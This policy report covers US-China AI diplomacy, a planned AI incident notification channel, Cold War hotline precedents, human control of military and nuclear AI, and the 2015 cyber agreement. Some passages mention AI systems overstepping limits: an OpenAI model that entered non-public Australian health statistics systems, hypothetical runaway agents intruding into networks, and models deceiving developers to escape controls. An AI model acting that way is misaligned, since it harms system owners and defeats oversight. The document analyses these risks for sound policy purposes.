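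A ban on open-weight models would be very hard to negotiate. The two governments could more realistically discuss what a developer should check before it publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. They could treat this as part of pre-release testing, so neither would have to call it a restriction on open models.

Chinese access to American models has received much less attention in the talks, at least in public. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and in September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would also refuse service to companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they are based. The American argument against access is that it would help China's armed forces and make distillation easier. Beijing's calls for inclusive development suggest support for wider access, but Chinese officials also have reasons to keep sensitive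 data from American companies, as the Kimi incident showed.

Bessent said in September that he wanted to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems", meaning a split into separate technological systems. Chip controls and blocked services contribute to such a split. In his prepared speech in November, he spoke instead of preventing a "misunderstanding" between the two systems, a more modest aim that is easier to reconcile with American policy.

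### Did the disputes delay or change the talks?

There is no direct evidence that any of these disputes delayed the AI talks. The first session took place later than Bessent had predicted in May, and he threatened sanctions during the wait. But Reuters reported plans for a September session on the same day he made the threat, and the session went ahead. The only explanation on record for the delay is that Beijing needed time to decide which ministries to send.

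The disputes had a clearer effect on the agenda. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation had turned the conversation to export controls. In New York, the Americans kept the subject off the agenda and China came anyway, perhaps because it wanted a successful summit later that week. That was some progress, although only the American side has said the subject was excluded. The Chinese may have raised chips privately or in the trade part of the meeting.

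The November rule is the most suspicious case. Washington issued it just before the Shenzhen summit, and neither government has announced that the AI round due that month took place. But there is only weak evidence that China held back in protest. The two governments don't appear to have announced a date for the round before the rule came out, so China had no publicly scheduled meeting to cancel. Neither Chinese ministry threatened the AI dialogue in its statement of 17 November. And when Xi met Trump two days later, he asked for closer coordination on AI's risks, which would be odd if China were boycotting talks on the subject.

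Before the summit, American officials said that Trump would not raise Nvidia and that the leaders would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). The same small group of officials had to prepare both the trade talks and the AI round, so a busy week could explain the missing session just as well as the chip dispute does.

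## How would the AI incident channel work?

The American and Chinese governments have published no rules for the incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026, and neither appears to have announced by early December that it was working. Bessent's remarks give a rough outline of the plan. Outside proposals and the older arrangements between Washington and Moscow help show what else it would need.

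### What the two governments have settled

Both governments have confirmed that there will be a channel for AI incidents. The word "serious" comes from the American side. In New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc adds that Bessent presented it as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. This makes the channel easier to set up, since the US Senate doesn't have to approve it, but also easier to abandon.

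In his November speech, Bessent said either country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, Newsroom America reports. On that description, the channel is mainly for governments to disclose their own country's incidents. It is less clear what would happen if a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital. Beijing might not regard that as an incident involving "its" model, and might not know about it. Victims will also often notice an attack before the developer does, so the channel would be much more useful if governments could ask each other questions through it.

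China has said very little about how it wants the channel to work. On 28 September, a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, whether the plan reflected the narrower American approach to AI, which focuses on safety and alerts, more than China's own. According to Sputnik, Guo restated China's preference for the United Nations and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua's report on Bessent's November speech, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), mentions the dialogue but not the channel. The omission may not be significant, because the article is a short account of a gala dinner.

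As EconoTimes noted on 17 November, the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent's word "promptly" sets no deadline. On 11 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* still described the channel as planned. Officials may have exchanged contact details since then without announcing it.

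The channel's limits are also unclear, because the two armed forces are to have their own memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a navy's experimental drone malfunctioned because of faulty AI, officials on both sides would need to know whether to use the AI channel or the military one.

### Why existing lines may not be enough

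The two countries already have a line between their leaders, another between their defence ministries, and the usual contacts through embassies. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations published in the newsletter Logogram, identifies gaps in these channels' speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

Expertise is probably the hardest gap to fill. A defence line connects officers who know about ships and aircraft but may not know what to ask about a runaway AI agent. The channel also needs protocols, because without agreed procedures whoever answers the phone has to improvise. It needs resilience because a serious AI incident could disable the networks that carry the warning.

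The two governments could also close these gaps by using existing lines. In a June 2024 Lawfare article, Christian Ruhl proposed either an "AI hotline" or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on those lines. He wanted either one to cover both military and civilian systems, which would avoid the problem of the misbehaving drone. Using the existing lines would be quicker, but the channel would then have the same problems they do, including calls that China has left unanswered.

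### From the incident to the warning

Before anyone can use the channel to warn of an incident, somebody has to notice it and realise that an AI system is involved. A laboratory that runs an agent on its own computers can usually reconstruct what the agent did, if it keeps good records and someone reads them. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what other people do with it, so the first to notice will probably be the victim or a security company, and what they see may look like ordinary hacking.

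The company then has to tell its own government, even though an admission could bring lawsuits, frighten customers and invite regulation. Some laws already require developers or other companies to report incidents, but legislators did not design them for alerting a foreign government.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
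| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A critical safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours | State authorities |
| China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Harm to a network or its data above a set level of severity | One hour for critical infrastructure, two for central government bodies, four for most other operators | The internet regulator, the police or the body that supervises the sector |

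The American deadlines in the table are far too long for an emergency, and the reports go to state officials, who do not conduct foreign policy. California may pass a report on to the federal government but doesn't have to. Its definition of an incident is also narrow. If no one has been hurt and no catastrophic risk has come true, it covers only cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

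The Chinese deadlines are much shorter, and reports of serious incidents reach the central government. But those rules apply to operators whose own networks suffer an incident, so a Chinese laboratory whose agent damages a network in Ohio has no obvious duty to report it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require companies to report some problems with their services, though mainly illegal content. So neither country seems to have a rule under which its government would reliably learn, within hours, that a domestic model was causing trouble abroad. Each government could fix this on its own.

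Once a government learns of an incident, it has to decide whether to tell its rival. The foreign ministry might want to send a warning at once, while the intelligence services might want to wait. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network through an unknown software flaw, a full explanation would reveal the flaw to Chinese officials before anyone had fixed it. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence services use them. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use.

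Officials could deal with this by splitting the warning in two. The first message would include only what the other side needs to protect itself and avoid misreading the incident: that an American model is active in its network, that nobody ordered this, and which internet addresses the model is using. The second message, explaining how the model got in, could wait until a fix was ready. It would also help to let a duty officer send the first message without the president's approval, since that decision could take longer than the attack.

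The two sides would then need to agree in advance on a standard form for the warning. It might state which model is involved, when the incident began, whether it is still going on and whom to call. Standard wording matters because the two governments don't use the same name for the technology. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical information that isn't sensitive. A short incident form would be a fair example.

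New export controls may soon give China another reason to be careful about sharing technical detail. Its commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to its export-control list, partly to stop AI from escaping control, according to EconoTimes. The ministries said normal international exchanges could continue, but Chinese engineers might still want official permission before explaining a model's workings to Americans during an incident.

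The receiver also has to be sure the message is real. AI can now easily imitate a voice or an official's writing, and a false warning could lead a government to disconnect a hospital or power company needlessly. The usual protections are an encrypted line, codes both sides exchange beforehand, and a return call through a different channel.

None of these protections can prove that a genuine message is honest. A government could launch a cyberattack and then report it as an accident. The receiver would have to judge from what the sender did next. Handing over records that help to shut the agent down would be stronger evidence of honesty than a denial, because it would undermine a deliberate attack.

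The last step is the response, and neither government has published anything about it. At a minimum, the receiver should confirm that it has the message and pass it to people who can act on it. It could also agree to share what it sees on its own networks and to hold off retaliating while both sides check the facts. Holding off would be hard for a government that thinks it may be under attack. Either government may also decide against sending another warning if the other doesn't answer or uses a warning to score political points in public.

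### The OpenAI case as an illustration

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.) OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes.

The incident did not involve China. But suppose, purely as an illustration, that the model had entered a Chinese government health statistics service instead.

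OpenAI could find out what had happened by checking its own records. The Chinese administrators would see only an intruder, which they might be able to trace to computers used by an American company. Based on what OpenAI has disclosed about the real case, California's law would probably not require a report, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived the company. If the Chinese service belonged to a central government body and its staff judged the intrusion severe enough, they would have two hours to report it.

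Chinese officials could therefore know about the intrusion on the first day while American officials knew nothing. If the Chinese then asked for an explanation, the Americans would deny any involvement, truthfully as far as they knew. To the Chinese, this would look just like the denial they would expect after an American spying operation.

Whether the case would call for a warning depends on the threshold the two governments set. It would qualify if any unauthorised entry into a government system counted, but not if the threshold were based on damage, since the model apparently caused no deaths or outages and took no personal records. Bessent's standard was national security, and a breach involving health statistics hardly seems to meet it. Chinese security officials might disagree if the intruder came from America's best-known AI company.

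This case probably wouldn't justify an emergency call, but it would justify a routine notice within a day or so, because the risk of a misreading is much greater than the damage. A channel with one level for emergencies and another for events that merely look bad could handle it. If the channel had only an emergency level, American officials would probably decide the matter was too small to report.

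*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives more serious examples, including the theft of a frontier model's weights by non-state actors and attacks by a compromised AI system on critical infrastructure in several countries. Hardly anyone would argue about those, so the two governments need written criteria mostly for cases like the Australian one.

### What Washington and Moscow did

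The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likens the channel to a nuclear hotline. The hotline was one of three separate arrangements that the United States and the Soviet Union built over 24 years, and at least one of the others is more useful for AI.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Soviet diplomats in Washington had sent their messages home through a telegraph company's messenger, and Lawfare quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that the embassy "could only pray" the messenger would hurry. The hotline carried text rather than speech, and each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate properly and think. Operators tested the line every hour.

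The line proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. An AI incident channel would similarly let one government explain an alarming event before the other draws the wrong conclusion.

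In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other at once of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The government that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Both promised to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, where this could lead to war. The duty to report therefore depended on the danger of a misunderstanding, and it covered things a government had seen but could not explain. A similar rule would suit AI incidents well, since the people involved may not know in the first hours what they are dealing with.

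The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The American one was in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry, and both had staff around the clock. The centers handled routine business, exchanging notices of missile launches and, later, the data that arms control treaties required, while leaders kept the hotline for crises. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for questions about serious cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used that link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election.

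| Feature | US-Soviet version | Could it work for AI incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | Text in the sender's own language | Yes, though some incidents may move too fast for slow translation |
| Constant staffing and tests | Duty officers at the centers; hourly tests of the hotline | Yes. This is cheap and needs no agreement about AI |
| Routine traffic | Notices of missile launches | Partly. The two sides would have to choose something harmless to report, such as planned exercises |
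| Agreed triggers | The 1971 list of nuclear incidents | Yes, but the list is harder to write |
| Duty to limit the damage | Make the weapon harmless | Only if the developer can still reach the model |
| Independent checks | Radar and satellites | Mostly no |

The nuclear model transfers poorly to AI mainly because AI lacks independent checks. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, whereas it is far harder to count algorithms or work out everything one can do. Governments can also fail to hide a nuclear accident. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced anything. A runaway AI agent leaves no such trace for other countries to detect, only entries in computer records, many of them held by the company with the most to lose.

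The most capable AI models belong to companies, so the AI channel depends on companies reporting incidents to their governments. The Soviet and American systems didn't need this step because governments owned the nuclear weapons and their officers reported accidents up a chain of command. Asialink also notes that one AI model can serve science, commerce and war, while the line between peaceful nuclear power and weapons is fairly clear. An official warned about a "model" may not be able to tell whether it is a customer-service product or a weapon.

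Missile launches are rare enough to announce one by one, but attempts to break into government networks happen every day, and some come from the other government's own hackers. If the threshold for reporting an incident were low, staff would soon ignore most of the messages.

The channel might also be too slow. Before the September summit, experts warned that autonomous AI could leave the two governments only minutes to prevent a nuclear crisis, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Their proposals included a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI and a rule that humans should control consequential cyberattacks. The rule would support the hotline, because a warning can stop a retaliatory attack only if a person still has to approve the attack.

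### LaRoche's argument for shared criteria

According to EconoTimes's summary, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a communication line alone would leave the main problem unsolved. He cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, but says Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed which incidents they should report to each other or what each should do after a report. He thinks one side could therefore misread a technical event as an attack.

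The OpenAI illustration supports his point. Even if both governments were honest and the channel worked perfectly, one could consider the intrusion too minor to report and the other could take its silence as proof of guilt. A government can draw conclusions from the other's silence only if it knows what the other would have reported.

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree on what to report until 1971. President Johnson used the line effectively in between, because he could see without a list of criteria that American warplanes heading for a war zone would worry Moscow. This suggests that Washington and Beijing could open the channel now and write the criteria later, as long as they do write them. Agreeing on a complete definition of an AI incident could take years.

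Nobody appears to have replied to LaRoche directly, but Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) put more emphasis on regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. Their point is compatible with his. Officials who talk every month would quickly find out that they disagree about what counts as an incident, and a written list would give them something to discuss.

It is also unclear whether hotlines work at all. *Call Me, Maybe? Hotlines and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a short investigation for Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found a clear theory of how hotlines should help but little empirical evidence that they do. It also noted that the most important pairs of rivals, including the United States and China, already have them. The lack of evidence is partly unavoidable, because severe crises are rare and nobody can rerun one without the hotline. Even so,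 it is a good reason not to treat the AI channel as a safeguard merely because it exists.

Washington and Beijing could test LaRoche's concern with a dozen invented cases. Officials from each side would decide separately which ones they would report and how soon, then compare their answers. They would not have to reveal secrets, and the cases they disagreed on would show where the criteria needed work.

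## What have the two sides agreed about AI in military and nuclear decisions?

Both governments have publicly confirmed only one agreement on this subject. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent has since described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi about military decisions in general, but China's account of their meeting does not include it.

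### The Lima statement of 16 November 2024

Biden and Xi met at the APEC summit in Peru two months before Biden left office. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Reuters, in a report published in Dawn, said China's official summary made the same point.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems, war plans or target lists that shape that decision. On other military uses of AI, the two leaders only stressed the need to consider the risks and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the readout.

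The United States had already taken this position. In 2022 it joined Britain and France in promising to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. In October 2024, a Biden memorandum prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

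China was slower to commit. GZERO Media mentions months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. At a briefing in Lima, a reporter told Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that China had recently refused to sign a document from a conference in Seoul. The reporter described the document as ruling out AI in nuclear launches.

Sullivan said "We did not have this agreement at Woodside" but would not explain why China had changed its position, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The statement did not require China to limit its arsenal or reveal anything about it, which may have made it easier for China to agree. The USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, notes that China had never made such a statement before.

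The Lima statement is political rather than legal. The presidents signed no treaty, and each government published its own summary. The American text doesn't define "control", provide for inspections or set any penalty for a breach. Sullivan called the statement a basic principle to build on, but answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out.

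### What Bessent reported in November 2026

Bessent described the newer understanding to the business channel CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
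- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These versions differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile. Both navies have guns that can do this automatically, because a sailor could not approve each shot in time. "Major" would exclude such weapons, so it is probably closer to what the leaders discussed. But Bessent did not define the word, so it is unclear whether it covers a cyberattack on a power grid or a raid by a hundred small drones.

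The Chinese readout confirms none of the three. In Xinhua's account, Xi made only a general appeal to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and did not mention armed forces.

It is unclear whether any White House document repeats Bessent's wording. Trump's remark about "minimum guardrails" fits Bessent's account but is not about weapons. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

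Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump and probably did not invent the exchange. Xi had already accepted the nuclear version in Lima, so he had little reason to object if Trump suggested something similar. But the trip had produced few tangible results, which gave the administration a reason to present something the leaders agreed on in conversation as an agreement between governments. Until China confirms it, it is safest to describe it as an American report of what the leaders said.

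### Involved, in control and in the loop

The differences between these words are easiest to see in a missile-warning system. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track the missiles later in their flight. Officers judge whether the signals show a real attack and brief the national leader. A missile can fly between the two countries in about half an hour, so the leader may have ten minutes or less to respond. If the leader orders a launch, crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out.

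AI could sort sensor data, separating missile launches from forest fires or sunlight on clouds. It could also recommend a launch by warning a leader that an attack is under way and proposing targets for retaliation. In the most extreme case, it could launch the missiles itself.

A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until a person approves. Military writers contrast this with "on the loop", where the system acts unless a person stops it. In the missile example, a human in the loop would have to order the launch, while a human on the loop would have a few minutes to cancel it.

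"Involved" is weaker, because it only requires someone to take part at some stage. A general who switched on an automatic launch system a year ago was arguably involved in whatever it does today.

The two governments have published no shared definition of "in control." The phrase is best understood to mean that a person has enough time and information to disagree with the machine, and the power to overrule it. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a recommendation that nobody can check is in the loop but has little control over the decision.

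| Wording | AI sorts sensor data | AI recommends a launch | AI launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima: "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Allowed | Allowed, if a person really makes the decision | Ruled out |
| Bessent: humans "involved in any military decisions" | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out only if no person took part at any stage |
| Bessent: AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
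| Xi: AI "always remains under human control" | Allowed, if people can check and correct it | Allowed, if people can check and reject it | Ruled out, if Xi meant it to cover weapons |

None of these statements would keep AI out of missile warning, although a mistake there could lead a human to start a nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A modern system might make fewer such mistakes, but an officer might be less willing to doubt a system with a long record of being right.

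The statements also leave unclear whether standing orders count as human control. A leader could instruct a system to retaliate automatically if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. The leader would have made that decision months or years before anyone knew the circumstances, but Washington and Beijing could each still call it human control if it suited them.

### What each country's own policy requires

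American nuclear policy goes further than the Lima statement. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover the work of officers who interpret warning data. Congress also made it American policy, in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

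American rules are looser for other weapons. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many such weapons before the armed forces develop or use them.

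China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. A weapon would be banned only if it operated without any human intervention, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China distinguished these "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones that stay under human control.

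China publishes less about its nuclear command than the United States does. Authority over the weapons rests with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, which Xi heads. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon believes it is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads arrive. The United States already keeps that option. Both leaders could therefore come to depend on quick and accurate warning systems, the area where using AI is most tempting and the agreed wording is weakest.

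### Why compliance is hard to check

Satellite photographs can show a missile silo, but not whether a person or a program gives the order to fire. To verify this, inspectors would need access to the computers and procedures that control the weapons. These are among each country's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who understood them might be able to block or fake a launch order.

Even giving inspectors full access might not settle the question. Often only a setting or a piece of software separates a system that recommends an attack from one that carries it out, so engineers could change the system the day after inspectors approved it. Inspectors could see that an officer has to press a button, but it would be much harder for them to tell whether the officer normally thinks about the recommendation or approves it automatically.

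There is also little existing inspection to build on. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). China never joined it, so the three biggest nuclear powers now have no treaty for counting each other's missiles, let alone examining their software.

The US and China could still make cheating a little harder and honest behaviour easier to recognise. They could tell each other which steps in a nuclear launch always require a person, and show how crews train for those steps. A launch system that needs two people to turn physical keys would be more reassuring than a promise about software, because a program can't turn a key. They could also agree to keep records of who approved an attack, which investigators could examine after an accident. These measures wouldn't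 prove compliance, but they would give each side more specific commitments to hold the other to than "human control".

### Do the statements matter?

The Lima statement mostly forbids something that neither government intended to do. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had said a few weeks earlier that AI should help commanders make decisions but never make them. The Chinese Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces itself, so it also seems very unlikely to give a machine control of its most powerful weapons.

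Statements of principle about nuclear weapons have a poor record too. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. Croucher notes that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the Shenzhen declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

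Sullivan argued for the Lima statement with the longer term in mind, as he thought it dangerous for two nuclear powers with advanced AI to be unable to agree on "basically anything" in this area. It also makes sense to agree before either side wants to automate its launch decisions. If missiles get faster and warning times shorter, some officers may argue that a human is too slow, and a ban will be much harder to negotiate once one country has built an automated launch system.

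The statement may also help American or Chinese officials who oppose a risky project, because they can point out that their president has publicly committed the country to human control. Each side also has slightly less reason to automate if it believes the other won't. That effect is probably small because neither can check what the other is doing, but the promise is easy to make, so even a small benefit justifies it.

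The understanding Bessent reported could matter more, because armed forces do want autonomy in conventional weapons. Enemies will try to jam a drone's radio link, and a drone that loses its link is useless unless it can continue by itself. A real rule against launching major attacks without human approval would therefore restrict something both militaries have reasons to develop. That would also make the rule harder to negotiate, and a remark in a television interview is weak evidence that the two governments have agreed on one.

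### Whether defence officials take part

Turning either statement into rules would require people who know how the weapons work, but there is no public sign that defence officials take part in the AI dialogue. As in Geneva, neither government has named a defence official as a participant, though a military adviser could have attended unannounced.

The separate work on military crisis communications could cover human control, but its announced purpose is to manage crises rather than set rules for weapons.

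In the Shenzhen declaration, China, Russia and the United States also promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, where AI in missile warning would be an obvious topic. Croucher notes that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the three countries would stay in touch at working level, but China still rejects three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller. Beijing might be more willing to discuss who or what may order a launch, since that would not require it to give up any warheads.

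## Have earlier US-China agreements and hotlines worked?

Earlier US-China agreements have worked in part, and mostly when relations were calm. Chinese intrusions into American companies' networks fell steeply around the time of a 2015 agreement on hacking. But the decline had begun before the agreement, and within three years American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The two militaries have had a hotline since 2008. Chinese staff answer test calls, but in a crisis the Americans have often failed to reach anyone senior.

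The cyber agreement is the precedent closest in subject to the AI dialogue, and the military links are the closest in purpose to the incident channel.

### The 2015 agreement on hacking for profit

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, he and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop spying on each other for national security. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) notes that no Chinese leader had accepted this distinction before. The Chinese text, published by China Daily (2015), uses almost the same words as the American one.

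China agreed under pressure. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that, according to news reports that summer, the Obama administration was ready to sanction Chinese state companies and senior officials linked to the thefts. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. The incident channel also had a summit deadline, but it required far less of China.

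The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime. Ministers were to meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of each side's responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. USITO's *US and China Hold Cyber Dialogue* reports that at their first meeting, that December, they agreed to set up a hotline and hold a joint exercise. They had launched the hotline by their third meeting, a year later. By that standard, the AI channel being unfinished after ten weeks is not alarming.

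The third meeting also produced a detailed work plan, described in the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). The two sides proposed to regularly exchange malicious internet addresses and samples of malicious code, write standard procedures for these exchanges, and tell each other whether the information had been useful. Officials working on the incident channel could reuse much of this plan. The feedback is especially valuable because without it, a government can meet its obligations by sending material the other doesn't need.

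The ministers planned to meet again in 2017, but the Trump administration replaced their dialogue with a new one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. The two governments used the new dialogue to reaffirm the 2015 promise that October, but it apparently never met again. There is little public information on whether anyone used the hotline in a serious case.

### How much did the hacking fall?

The best-known figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye counted 262 successful remote break-ins to victims' networks by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, including 182 in the United States.

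There were 60 active break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016, according to Segal and Laskai. The monthly number peaked at more than 70 in April 2014, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 percent fall in two years and said that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

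FireEye's own analysts found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. They saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment. Segal (2016) warned in *Cyber Week in Review* that the figures did not prove the agreement was working.

| Explanation for the fall | Evidence for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | Break-ins stayed low after September 2015 | The fall began more than a year earlier |
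| American pressure | Prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the fall | Little besides the timing supports it |
| Xi's reforms of the armed forces and campaign against corruption | They gave him more control over officers who hacked for their own gain | The main reorganisation of cyber forces came at the end of 2015, too late to start the fall |
| Better concealment | China was shifting work from noisy army hackers to more skilled spies | Nobody can count the break-ins that nobody detected |

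American pressure probably helped start the decline in Chinese hacking of the US, and the agreement probably helped keep attacks down for a while. MIT Technology Review found that some Obama officials also credited their own tough measures, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Segal and Laskai note that Chinese attacks on other countries increased in 2015, particularly in Southeast Asia. This suggests that Beijing held back for the sake of its relations with Washington, and not simply because it had lost interest in hacking.

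In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was violating the agreement but that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since the two presidents made it, Reuters reported. This may be the best evidence in the agreement's favor, because it comes from someone who was accusing China of breaking it.

### Why the cyber agreement broke down

In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative found that Chinese cyber-espionage against American companies "persists and continues to evolve", as quoted in The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h*.

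Others were less sure. In July 2018, the State Department was still only "monitoring" China's compliance with the agreement (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). James Lewis, a cyber expert at CSIS, said that month that "most people think it's holding" but that the trade war could end it (Mitchell, *CSIS' Lewis*). In November, Joyce told a conference that China's behaviour had worsened over the past year, Bloomberg reported.

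Experts could disagree for so long partly because the two presidents had never defined the line between commercial hacking and hacking for national security. FireEye's analysts watched one group collect files on navigation software at an American technology company. Such software can guide an airliner or a missile, and the analysts could not tell which use the thieves intended. CNAS (2018), an American think tank, found fairly little evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the terms. Because "AI incident" is also undefined, either government could keep quiet about an event and still claim to have kept its word.

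Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of the hacking. Beijing may always have meant to continue and only wanted to avoid getting caught, or it may have decided during the trade war that it had little to gain from restraint. The trade war can't explain all of it, because prosecutors dated the Trimble theft to January 2016, a year before Trump took office. Burke adds that Xi may have seen the agreement as a personal promise to Obama that lapsed when Obama left office. If so, an AI dialogue that depends heavily on Trump and Xi could also lapse when Trump's term ends in January 2029.

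The incident channel is also harder for outsiders to monitor than the cyber agreement was. Private companies could investigate break-ins on American networks and publish the numbers, which gave outsiders some idea whether China was keeping its promise. They would have no way to count the AI warnings that either government decided not to send.

### What happened to the military lines in a crisis

The oldest of the military arrangements is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. It created no emergency line, and it had no detailed rules for how ships and aircraft should behave until the two sides added voluntary ones in 2014.

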